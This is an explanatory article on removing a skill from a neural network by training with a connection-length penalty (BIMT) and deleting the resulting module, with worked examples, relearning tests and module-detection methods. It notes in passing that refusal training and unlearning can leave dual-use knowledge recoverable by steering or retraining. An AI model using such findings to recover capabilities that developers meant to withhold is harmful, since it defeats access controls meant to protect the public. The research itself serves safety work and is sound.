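# Removing a skill from a neural network by cutting out a spatially localized module

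## What it means to remove a skill by deleting part of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set during training by repeated correction on examples. One trained network usually has many skills. A language model that answers questions about medieval history may also write computer code and explain how viruses replicate, using the same numbers. Developers sometimes want to remove one skill and leave the rest unchanged. One idea is to train the network so that the parts serving a skill end up close together in an assigned space, and then delete that cluster. Ablation means disabling part of a trained network, by deleting it or overwriting its values, to see what changes.

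### Neurons, weights and training

The basic part is the neuron, or unit. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons stand in layers, and in a fully connected layer every neuron receives every output of the layer before. Those between the input and the output are hidden units. For a network with a single hidden layer of N neurons, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the whole function as

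$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where w_j holds the incoming weights of neuron j, b_j is its bias and a_j holds its outgoing weights. Each hidden neuron contributes one term to a sum, so deleting a neuron means striking out its term.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is high when the outputs are far from the correct ones. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers can add a penalty to the loss to favour some kinds of network over others. The L1 penalty charges for the absolute size of every weight:

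$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The penalty pushes each weight toward zero with the same strength λ however small the weight is, so any weight that does too little to reduce the prediction loss ends at or near zero, and the network becomes sparse.

### Removing a skill and suppressing it

Developers usually want to delete a skill because the knowledge behind it is dual-use. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge a model needs to help with vaccine manufacture overlaps with the knowledge it needs to help with biological weapons. A developer might want to give virologists the full model and everyone else a version without the virology. The most reliable way is to train a separate model for each group of users on data that leaves out the restricted material, but this multiplies the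 cost of training by the number of versions. If the developer could delete the virology from a finished model, a single training run would produce both versions.

A developer can more easily train the model to refuse certain requests, or filter its outputs. Roland and colleagues object that these measures restrict the model's outputs but leave the capability intact, so a determined user may still extract it. The danger is greatest when the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then retrain the model. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard, which they call robust unlearning. The model must lack the internal mechanism or knowledge that the task requires, not just perform poorly on the task.

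Many methods meant to make a trained model "unlearn" something seem to fall short of this. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that form during unlearning and suppress the target knowledge in the model's output, while the knowledge stays in place. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports recovering supposedly unlearned knowledge with a steering vector, a shift added to the model's internal activations. Such a general shift carries far too little information to supply the answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

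Deleting neurons removes whatever they stored, but the skill may still return through the neurons that remain. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to pick out names in text, and ranked its neurons by how distinctively they responded to place names. They then set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score for recognizing names of all kinds, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it was back at 0.915. But the original training had taken only three passes, so it is hard to say how much of the skill survived the deletion without knowing how quickly a model that had never learned the task would reach that score.

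### Three tests for a clean removal

A cut therefore has to pass three tests. It passes the forgetting test if performance falls on the forget data, the examples that exercise the target skill. It passes the retention test if performance holds on the retain data, which exercise all the skills that should survive. Any loss there is collateral damage. The cut passes the relearning test if the skill does not come back quickly when the experimenter briefly retrains the ablated network on forget data.

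Cloud and colleagues tested removal methods on a small language model trained on children's stories, with stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands as the forget data. They measured how much the loss on those stories rose after the removal, the loss on all the other stories, and how much of the rise remained after retraining on 64 forest stories. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which retrains a finished model to corrupt its internal representations of the forget data, produced the highest loss on the forest stories of any method when every forget story carried a label, but retraining reversed most of the increase.

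Any network that can learn will relearn a removed skill with enough data, so the natural way to judge whether it relearns quickly is to compare it with a network that never saw the forget data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for biology in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using models trained on English Wikipedia. The RMU model needed 50 steps of retraining to get back to the biology loss of an ordinary model, while a model trained without any articles on biology or its neighbouring subjects needed 350. By this measure, gradient routing followed by deletion worked about as well as leaving those articles out. In gradient routing, labels decide which part of the network each example may update, and after the researchers deleted the part reserved for biology, the model also needed 350 steps.

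The result of a relearning test also depends on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested several unlearning methods, comparing retraining on text about the forgotten topic with retraining on text that shared only its sentence structure. In one setting, retraining on the topical text recovered nothing even after many steps, while retraining on the structurally similar text restored the forgotten keywords within a few updates. A network may therefore pass a relearning test only because the experimenter retrained it on the wrong examples.

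### A worked example

A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show how the tests come apart. Let it have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, neither ever negative, so that the ReLU changes nothing. The hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_3 = x_2$$

and there are two outputs, A for the target skill and B for the retained skill:

$$A = h_1 + 3h_2, \qquad B = 2h_2 + h_3$$

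When both inputs equal 1, the hidden neurons give 1, 2 and 1, so A is 7 and B is 5. Suppose these are the correct answers.

| Deleted neurons | Output A (target skill) | Output B (retained skill) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 5 |
| h₁ | 6 | 5 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 1 |

Deleting h₁ and h₂, the two neurons A depends on, reduces A to zero and passes the forgetting test, but it also reduces B from 5 to 1 and fails the retention test badly. Deleting only h₁ leaves B unchanged, but A keeps six-sevenths of its value. No choice of whole neurons removes A and leaves B unchanged, because h₂ is a shared hidden unit, meaning an internal neuron whose output two or more skills depend on.

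One could instead cut connections by deleting the two weights that lead into A. This gives A = 0 and B = 5, which passes both the forgetting and retention tests. But h₁ and h₂ still compute everything A needs, and two forget examples are enough to determine the missing weights exactly. One has inputs (1, 1) and answer 7, and the other has inputs (1, 0) and answer 4. The cut has only suppressed the skill, and the relearning test would detect this.

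### Dense wiring, closeness and a common job

Deleting a cluster of neurons to remove a skill works only if the same neurons are densely connected to one another, sit close together, and do a single job. Each of these properties can occur without the other two, but the word "modular" is used for all three. Here, a module is a group of neurons more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the network, much as *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines it for networks treated as graphs. A spatially localized module is a module whose neurons were also assigned nearby positions for training. A functional module is a group of neurons that together do one identifiable job, wherever they sit.

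Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested directly whether dense wiring alone makes parts of a network specialize. They built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each, densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other, with no positions assigned to any neuron. Each half received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The halves could have specialized easily, since each needed to tell the other only whether its own digit was odd or even. Béna and Goodman measured how separate the wiring was with an index Q, which compares the connections inside groups with what chance would give, and which cannot exceed 0.5 for two equal groups. They found little or no specialization at Q = 0.35, which by their formula corresponds to about 18% of the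 possible connections between the halves. Two of their three measures of specialization began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of those connections were present. Q counts connections and ignores their strength, so it may overstate the separation in a network where a few strong connections carry most of the signal. Even so, the experiment shows that function can't be reliably inferred from wiring alone.

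Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), introduced by Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) in *Seeing Is Believing*, penalizes each connection for its length. Before training, while the weights are still random, it gives the neurons in each layer evenly spaced positions on a line. At that point, two neighbours in a layer share only their closeness, with no connection to each other and no common function.

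Neurons can share a function without being connected to each other or close together. In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden neurons connect only to the inputs and outputs, so ten of them that together handle Spanish form a functional module with no internal connections. Lo and colleagues chose neurons by their response to place names, regardless of where they were in the model.

A skill can be separable even when no group of neurons is dedicated to it. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, test for separability using double dissociation, a criterion from neuroscience. It is met when damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks, whose hidden neurons feed back into one another, on eleven cognitive tasks and tried to separate two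 that have no computation in common. With a nonlinearity called softplus, 74% of the neurons were specialized for one task or the other, and deleting neurons gave a clear double dissociation, 0.59 on the researchers' index. With tanh, a nonlinearity that levels off at both ends, the same procedure scored 0.00 because collateral damage outweighed the selective effect. But the tasks were still separable. When the researchers rotated the space of activations so that each new axis mixed many neurons, and deleted along those axes, the index rose to 0.37. A less restricted linear transformation raised it to 0.47. Deleting a spatial cluster removes whole neurons, so it would miss this separation in a network like the tanh one.

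### Why an ordinary layer has no layout

In a standard network "close together" has no meaning within a layer. The formula for the single hidden layer is a sum, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If two hidden neurons trade places and take their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. In matrix form, let W hold all the incoming weights, b the biases and A the outgoing weights, and let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

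$$A P^{\top}\sigma\big(P(Wx+b)\big) = A P^{\top}P\,\sigma(Wx+b) = A\,\sigma(Wx+b)$$

The first step holds because σ acts on each neuron separately, and the second because P⊤ undoes the reordering by P, so P⊤P is the identity. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) states the same symmetry for networks of any depth. The L1 penalty does not change either, since it adds up the same absolute values in a different order. A penalty on squared weights is unchanged for the same reason. Exchanging two neurons in a hidden layer therefore leaves the whole training objective unchanged, as *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) points out.

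Although the order of the layers is fixed, the neurons in a layer of 100 can be arranged in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways, all with the same loss. Gradient descent doesn't favor an arrangement that puts the neurons for Spanish side by side, and if the starting weights are independent random draws from one distribution, every arrangement is equally likely.

Liu and colleagues conjecture that this symmetry is why artificial networks are less modular than brains, where a longer nerve fibre uses more energy and space and delays the signal. Penalizing length breaks the symmetry, because two orderings of the same neurons can now receive different penalties. BIMT therefore swaps neurons within a layer whenever a swap shortens the wiring. But a swap alone cannot make a skill easier to remove, because h₂ in the worked example contributes to both outputs wherever it is placed. The length penalty has to act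 on the weights to change which neurons contribute to which skill.

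## How a charge on connection length produces clusters

In BIMT, gradient descent shrinks the weights of long connections, and every few hundred steps a search moves strongly connected neurons to positions where their connections are shorter. Together, these steps turn a dense network into a sparse one in which connected neurons are close together.

### Positions and lengths

Liu and colleagues lay a fully connected network out on a plane. Each layer is a row, and the rows stand a height y* apart. Neuron j in a layer of n neurons has the horizontal position x = j/n, so wide and narrow layers fill the same width. Connections run only between neighbouring rows, and the length of a connection is

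$$d = A\,|\Delta x| + y_*$$

where Δx is the difference between the two horizontal positions and the constant A sets how much sideways distance counts. The method then charges each connection its absolute weight times its length, and each bias its absolute value times y*:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\Big(\sum d\,|w| + \sum y_*\,|b|\Big)$$

If A is zero, every connection has the same length and only the ordinary L1 penalty remains. If A is above zero, the penalty pushes each weight toward zero with strength λd instead of λ, so a weight stays nonzero only if shrinking it would raise the prediction loss faster than it lowers the penalty. Liu and colleagues set A to 2 and y* to 0.1 in their experiments with mathematical formulas. A connection straight up to the next layer then has length 0.1, and one that crosses the full width of a wide layer has length almost 2.1.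 The long connection therefore has to be about 20 times as useful as the short one to stay nonzero.

Neurons in the same row have no connections to each other, so a cluster is a vertical strip that runs through several rows. Strips form because neurons keep their connections to the neurons they depend on heavily and lose the rest. In one experiment, a network was trained to classify points from two interlocking crescents. It mostly learned to fit the data for the first 1,000 steps, then lost connections until only six useful hidden neurons remained. The strength of the length penalty, λ, was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000, and 0.001 for the last 5,000.

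### Why gradient descent needs help from swaps

Gradient descent changes weights but cannot move neurons. It could in principle transfer a neuron's function to a better-placed one, but the transfer usually has to pass through a state with higher total loss.

Suppose a ReLU neuron passes a positive input to an output through two connections of length 3, while an idle neuron in the same layer has connections of length 1. The strength of the signal is the product of the two weights, and the task requires it to be 1. The cheapest way to achieve this is to set both weights to 1, which costs 3 + 3 = 6. The idle neuron could do the same job for 2. If it takes over a share s of the signal, its two weights are each √s, and the cost of both neurons together is

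$$6\sqrt{1-s} + 2\sqrt{s}$$

The penalty on connection length is 6 when the farther neuron carries the whole signal and 2 when the nearer one does, but it rises to about 6.3 when the nearer neuron carries a tenth of the signal. Gradient descent only goes downhill, so the transfer never begins. If the nearer neuron already serves another function, the transfer would also disrupt that function.

Liu and colleagues saw networks get stuck in this way. They trained a network with two hidden layers to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. With the length penalty but no swaps, some long connections remained. When they added swaps, the network formed two parallel modules, presumably one for each product. Its test loss was slightly higher than that of a network trained without any penalty, but lower than with L1 alone.

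Since trying every ordering of a layer is out of the question, BIMT considers only the neurons that matter most to the wiring cost. It gives each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute weights of all its connections:

$$s_{\text{neuron}} = \sum |w_{\text{in}}| + \sum |w_{\text{out}}|$$

For each of the k highest-scoring neurons in a layer, the search calculates how swapping it with each of the layer's other neurons would change the penalty on connection length, then makes the swap that reduces the penalty most, if any does. In the formula experiments, k was 6 and the search ran every 200 steps. Each search of a 100-neuron layer therefore required 594 comparisons.

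Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes only their order, so the network still computes the same function. BIMT can also move input and output neurons, because each still represents the same input or output after the move. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, they kept the input pixels fixed but let the outputs move. The outputs for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other, probably because the digits look alike.

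### One swap in a four-neuron network

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, u and v, with no biases:

$$u = 0.2x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad v = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$$

At first, u sits directly above x₁ and v directly above x₂. The horizontal positions in a row of two are 1/2 and 1. With A = 2 and y* = 0.1, a straight connection has length 0.1 and a crossing one has length 2 × 1/2 + 0.1 = 1.1. Then u and v swap places.

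| Connection | Weight | Length before | Cost before | Length after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to v | 3 | 1.1 | 3.30 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| x₂ to u | 2 | 1.1 | 2.20 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| x₁ to u | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| x₂ to v | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Total | | | 5.53 | | 0.83 |

The swap reduces the length penalty by 85% without changing the outputs. If both inputs are 1, for example, u is 2.2 and v is 3.1 in either arrangement. But the two weak connections are now the long ones, so gradient descent's push on them toward zero is eleven times stronger. If the task doesn't require them, they disappear, leaving two separate strips, one from x₁ to v and the other from x₂ to u. If the task requires the connection from x₁ to u, it stays and the strips remain joined.

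### Nothing in the loss names a skill

The loss contains prediction errors, weights, biases and connection lengths. None of its terms labels examples by skill, so a developer cannot use it to place virology in a particular part of the network. Whether a cluster corresponds to a skill depends on how the network's computation happens to divide.

A network can divide cleanly when its outputs have nothing in common. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two formulas, one using only x₂ and x₄ and the other only x₁ and x₃, and it split into two parallel modules with no inputs in common. The form of the modules also depends on chance. The researchers added random noise to the starting weights of networks trained to add numbers modulo 59. Even noise with a standard deviation of one millionth led to quite different wiring between the second layer and the output, although the modules mostly stayed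 in the same places.

Older work on favouring short connections in trained networks gives another reason for caution. The idea goes back at least to Jacobs and Jordan in 1992. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) note in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that an early learning experiment of this kind produced more modular networks, but that others failed to replicate the result with different learning algorithms. Clune and his colleagues used simulated evolution instead. Their networks received eight pixels and had to decide whether particular patterns appeared in both the left and right halves. In some trials selection rewarded only performance, and in others it also favoured a low sum of squared connection lengths.

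After 25,000 generations, the median modularity index Q was 0.42 with the penalty on connection length and 0.18 without it. The best two-way division of the network separated the left inputs from the right, matching the two halves of the problem, in 56% of trials with the penalty and in none without it. The penalty also raised modularity on a problem that has no separate halves, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. It can thus produce modules even when there are no separate skills for them to hold. Clune and colleagues got similar results when they penalized the number of connections and ignored length, which suggests that length affects where modules sit more than whether they form.

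A cluster may still help a researcher who is looking for a particular function. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) compared BIMT with four other ways of training a small digit classifier. Nainani looked for the neurons that detect closed loops, using pairs of digits such as 3 and 8, and reports that an automated search was faster and found better circuits in the BIMT network. But the design had only one network per training method, and the confidence intervals came from resampling the images, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which the noise experiment suggests is considerable.

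### Clusters in a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, hidden neurons can connect to one another directly, so a cluster can be a compact patch. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, placed 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid in a unit square and trained the network on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. They charged all the weights and biases the ordinary L1 penalty, and added a charge for length on the connections between hidden neurons only:

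$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\Big(\sum |w| + \sum |b| + A\sum_{\text{hidden}} d\,|w|\Big)$$

Training left about 100 important neurons, concentrated in the middle of the grid. To test whether neurons with similar roles were close together, Liu, Khona and colleagues grouped these neurons by how much the activity of each varied in each task, without using their positions. They then measured how spread out each group was, and how many neurons had no member of their own group among their eight neighbours. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. The BIMT network scored well below its shuffled versions on both measures, so its neurons with similar roles were closer together than chance would explain. Networks trained with plain L1 or with no penalty looked no different from their own shuffles.

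The clusters were still connected to one another. Connection strength fell quickly with distance, as intended, but peaked again at a distance of about 0.6, or twelve grid steps. Liu, Khona and colleagues think that these long connections probably link different modules. The length penalty discourages such links, but training preserves them when the tasks depend on them enough.

Liu, Khona and colleagues took the 20 tasks from work that Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues published in 2019. The tasks draw on a shared pool of subtasks, and the efficient solution is to have one cluster for each subtask and use it in every task that needs it. Such a cluster is a functional module, but its function is a component of several tasks, so removing it might damage all of them. Liu, Khona and colleagues report no lesion test, in which they would have disabled one cluster and measured performance on every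 task.

The main result held when the researchers arranged the neurons in a line and when they trained on 84 harder tasks. On the grid, BIMT gave lower error than L1 for the same number of active neurons or the same total wiring length, but in a line it did only about as well as L1.

### A logarithmic charge, applied late

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, adapted the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. Their agents moved around small grids to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, or to reach the correct one of two keys. The network that chose the actions had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They replaced the charge on each connection with

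$$\lambda \log\big((d-d_s)\,|w| + 1\big)$$

An L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for a single weight of 2, while the logarithmic version penalizes the pair more. If d − d_s is 1, the logarithmic penalty is about 1.39 for the pair and about 1.10 for the single weight. It therefore favours a few strong connections over many weak ones, and in the paper's tests it gave more isolated modules than L1 for the same performance. Isolation is the share of a module's total connection weight that stays inside the module.

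The constant d_s sets how much the charge depends on length. Connections in this layout are between 1 and √2 long. Soligo and colleagues set d_s to 0.95, so for small weights the charge on the longest connections is about nine times the charge on the shortest. When they set it to 1, which removes the charge on the shortest connections, the modules were highly isolated but matched poorly with the groups of neurons whose activity rose and fell together. A training method can therefore produce well-isolated modules without separating the network's functions.

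They also changed the timing of the penalty, which is absent for the first 20% of training and then grows to full strength by the 30% mark, so the agent has already learned something useful before the network becomes sparse. After 4 million frames, they prune the network by setting to zero every weight below 1% of the largest in its layer and removing hidden neurons whose total connection weight falls below a similar threshold. Then they train for another 2 million frames with no penalty. (An appendix to the paper instead describes the split as 80% and 20% of training.) The modules survive this last stage because the pruned connections stay fixed at zero, whereas without pruning they could grow back.

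The agents developed a separate module for each axis of movement, such as left and right or up and down. Soligo and colleagues retrained the networks without the distance term, and then without the relocation of neurons. They found that the distance term and the relocation both made the modules more isolated, though less so when the penalty was strong. Only the distance term improved the match between the modules in the wiring and the groups of neurons that were active together. That match matters more than isolation for removing a skill, because a developer can't target a specific skill by deleting a module with no clear function, however well isolated it is.

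### What the penalty costs

Training a network to keep its connections short somewhat reduces its accuracy. Liu and colleagues reported the following results in 2023, measuring loss in four tasks and accuracy in the others.

| Task | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with independent parts (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared parts (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Formula with nested parts (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
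| Linear regression from an example in the input (loss) | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Two crescents (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations of four objects (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

They call the drop in performance modest, which it is in absolute terms, but the relative changes are larger. The loss rose by about 28% on the formulas with independent parts, nearly eightfold on those with shared parts, and about elevenfold on the nested formula. On MNIST, accuracy fell by half a percentage point, which means a third more errors. These tasks are easy for a neural network, and accuracy on three of them was 100% with or without BIMT, so the table is weak evidence of how much BIMT would hurt performance on a task that strains the network's capacity.

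At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the agents' average return fell by 11.4% in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one, and only 0.8% in the key task. In these tasks, average return equals the success rate. Training took 17% longer on average, mostly because of the penalty rather than the relocation of neurons. The final networks had between 89% and 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty, so they need less computation to run.

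Stronger penalties separated the modules further, but the agents also relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles, until the network took only the goal into account. The penalty had in effect removed part of a skill that nobody had chosen to remove. Measurements of collateral damage should therefore compare the ablated network with one trained without the penalty, because a comparison with the same network just before the cut would miss the damage the penalty had already done.

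### Other layouts and larger models

In *Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks*, Wołczyk, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) used gradient descent to adjust neurons' positions directly, rather than swapping neurons between fixed positions. They penalized connection length and added a repulsive force, without which the neurons could crowd together and make every connection short. When they trained one network to classify both digits and pictures of clothing, its neurons separated into two clusters, one for each task. They chose a sigmoid nonlinearity because a ReLU network can reduce the penalty without moving any neurons. Halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weights leaves its effect on the next layer unchanged. In a network like theirs, where the penalty applies only to the later layers, the weights there could shrink while earlier ones grew to compensate.

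Erb, Boccato and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions*, went further than a length penalty and eliminated separate weights. The strength of each connection is one divided by the distance between its neurons, and the sending neuron determines its sign. This network reached 92.2% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.5% for an ordinary network with the same number of neurons. An ordinary network with only 14 hidden neurons, and about as many trainable parameters as the spatial one, reached 94.3%. A length penalty is less rigid because it allows a connection to be both long and strong if the benefit to the task outweighs the penalty.

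More recent work still penalizes connection length in small networks, often to study questions in neuroscience. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) reports that modularity rises steadily as a distance-based penalty gets stronger. When the penalty doesn't depend on distance, modularity peaks at a lower penalty strength and then declines. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses the coordinates of real neurons in some of its recurrent networks, and multiplies the penalty on each connection by a measure of how easily signals can travel between the two neurons by routes of any length. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* studies the trade-off between reducing wiring and maintaining performance in networks with 131 recurrent units.

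Swapping is harder in transformers, the architecture that large language models use. Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on a transformer with two layers and a single attention head in each. Where an attention layer has several heads, they work independently, so a neuron can swap places only with others in the same head, although whole heads in the same layer can also be swapped. The layers all read from and write to a shared set of values, called the residual stream, so any reordering of that stream has to be the same in every layer. A skill's neurons therefore can't be in one order in an early layer and another in a later one. The researchers also removed layer normalization, which rescales activations and works against sparsity. Removing it did no harm with two layers, but they left open how to handle it properly and whether the method works in large language models.

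No one appears to have published a large language model trained with a BIMT-style length penalty. Existing language models with a spatial layout use other methods. *TopoLM* (2024) adds a loss term that rewards correlated activity between neighbouring neurons. Its model scored slightly lower than an ordinary one on a grammar test and about the same on other language tasks. *TopoNets* (2025) also adds a spatial loss term, to both vision and language models, while *Topoformer* (2025) builds locality into the attention calculation by pooling signals from nearby units. These methods can bring neurons with similar responses together, but they don't penalize long connections, so the neurons in a patch may still depend heavily on distant ones. A patch therefore need not be a module in the sense used here.

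Ordinary language models may already have some of the specialization that a length penalty is supposed to encourage. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning rely on largely distinct sets of neurons, although nothing in the training loss penalizes the number of active neurons. If so, a length penalty is not needed to produce broad functional modules like these. It would still add a position for each neuron and reduce the connections between groups, and having fewer connections would make a group easier to remove.

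## Finding the module that holds a skill and cutting it out

Training with a length penalty produces clusters, but it doesn't identify which neurons belong to each cluster or what each cluster does. Before deleting anything, a developer has to draw a boundary around a cluster, work out what it does, and choose a way to disable it.

### Drawing the boundary

Liu and colleagues found the modules in their networks by eye. They drew each network with thicker lines for larger weights, relative to the largest weight in the same layer. In the network that adds numbers modulo 59, they saw three branches and disabled each in turn. The diagrams include every weight, but the thinnest lines are too faint to see, so an apparent gap between two clusters may contain many weak connections. Inspection by eye also stops working once a network has thousands of neurons.

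The Louvain algorithm, a standard way to find communities in a network of any kind, automates the search. It looks for the grouping with the highest modularity index Q, which for weighted connections is

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{m} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here m is the total weight of all connections, W_c is the weight inside group c, and K_c is found by summing each neuron's total connection weight over the group. The first term is the share of weight inside the group, and the second is the share expected by chance. The algorithm moves neurons between groups as long as Q rises, then treats each group as a single node and repeats. The developer doesn't need to know the number of modules in advance.

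Soligo and colleagues found that this works poorly on layered networks. The comparison with chance assumes that any two neurons could be connected, but in these networks only neurons in neighbouring layers can be. A module that runs from input to output therefore has few internal connections for its size, and the algorithm tends to break it up.

Take two separate strips, each a chain of six neurons joined by five connections of weight 1. The total weight m is 10. Treating each strip as one module gives

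$$Q = 2\left[\frac{5}{10} - \left(\frac{10}{20}\right)^2\right] = 0.50$$

and cutting each strip in half gives

$$Q = 4\left[\frac{2}{10} - \left(\frac{5}{20}\right)^2\right] = 0.55$$

The wrong grouping scores higher, even though the strips are not connected to each other. A developer who deleted one of its groups would leave half the chain in place.

Input layers cause a different error. One input often feeds many neurons in the first hidden layer, and these connections look like a dense group. The algorithm may then put the input and all those neurons into one module, even if the neurons have different functions. This happened in the key task, because the modules for both axes of movement depend on which key is the target.

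Soligo and colleagues repaired the method in two ways. They left the input neurons out of the first grouping, then added each one to the group it was most strongly connected to. They also merged neighbouring groups, each time choosing the merger that most increased the sum of two scores, until no merger increased it.

One score is isolation, which for a module C is

$$I(C) = \frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}} + W_{\text{ext}}}$$

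where W_int is the absolute weight of the connections inside the module and W_ext is that of the connections crossing its boundary in either direction. The score for a whole network is the average over its modules. A network with only one module scores zero, since otherwise merging everything would give a perfect result.

The other score, correlation alignment, compares the wiring with the neurons' activity. The researchers ran each agent for 10,000 episodes and calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons. They grouped the neurons again using these correlations in place of weights, then compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two groupings place the same pairs of neurons together or apart, corrected for chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Merging modules tends to increase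 isolation because boundary connections become internal. Correlation alignment is therefore the main safeguard against merging modules that do different things.

The table gives averages over eight penalty strengths, from the results for three tasks with ten training runs each.

| Detection method | Isolation | Correlation alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Louvain | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Louvain with merging | 0.89 | 0.65 |
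| Louvain with merging, inputs added last | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Adding the inputs last made little difference on average, but in the key task it increased alignment from 0.29 to 0.65 at the strongest penalty. Since the merging step maximizes these same two scores, their improvement is weak evidence that the boundaries are right. A better test is to disable a module and see whether the agent loses one identifiable ability.

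### Why high isolation does not limit the damage

A module with an internal weight of 18 and a boundary weight of 2 has an isolation of 18/(18 + 2) = 0.9. It would be natural to conclude that deleting it can do only slight damage to the rest of the network, but the score doesn't guarantee this. A connection carries its weight multiplied by the sending neuron's activation, and isolation ignores the activation. If the developer deletes module C, the input to a retained neuron i changes by

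$$\Delta z_i = -\sum_{j \in C} w_{ij}h_j$$

where h_j is the activation of neuron j and w_ij is the weight of its connection to neuron i. Suppose two connections cross the boundary, both leading to the same retained neuron. One has a weight of 1.9 but comes from a neuron that is silent on the retain data. The other has a weight of only 0.1 and comes from a neuron with an activation of 50. Deleting the module removes a signal of 5, all of it through the weaker connection. If the retained neuron's other inputs add up to 1, its total input falls from 6 to 1.

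Isolation also ignores the direction of connections. If the connections that make up the boundary weight of 2 all lead into the module, deleting the module has no effect on the neurons outside it, but the isolation is 0.9 whichever way they lead.

The isolation score can change while the network's function stays the same. Suppose all the boundary weight comes from one ReLU neuron with no bias, whose incoming weights are all internal and add up to 2. Multiplying those incoming weights by ten and dividing the outgoing ones by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The internal weight is now 36 and the boundary weight 0.2, so isolation rises to 0.994, but deleting the module does exactly as much damage as before. A length penalty discourages such lopsided weights, and Soligo and colleagues consider a weight's size a fairly good guide to its importance in their networks, but a developer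 planning a deletion should still use retain data to measure the signals that leave the module.

### A well-separated module may have no clear function

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, extended their experiment with two densely connected halves, each given an image of a digit. They measured specialization in three ways that would also work on a cluster. They trained a new classifier to read each digit from one half's activity. They trained a readout on both halves, then disabled one half to see which digit became harder to recognize. They also changed one digit but not the other to see how similar a half's activity remained. Specialization was again weak unless the halves were almost completely separate.

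Specialization also increased when each half had few neurons. It disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because recognizing one then largely revealed the other. When both halves received both images, specialization was weaker and depended mainly on whether each half was too small to recognize both digits on its own. If this holds more widely, deleting a module may be a poor way to remove a skill from a large network with spare capacity, because training does little to keep that network's skills separate.

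That experiment did not include a length penalty, but Béna (2026) tested one in *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence*. Recurrent networks had to follow a path through a grid and apply the function named in each cell to a list of numbers. Béna tested the length penalty with five layouts, which assigned distances between neurons in different ways, and compared it with an L1 penalty that ignored distance, keeping the number of connections equal. Penalizing distance raised Q by an average of 0.03 to 0.13, depending on the layout.

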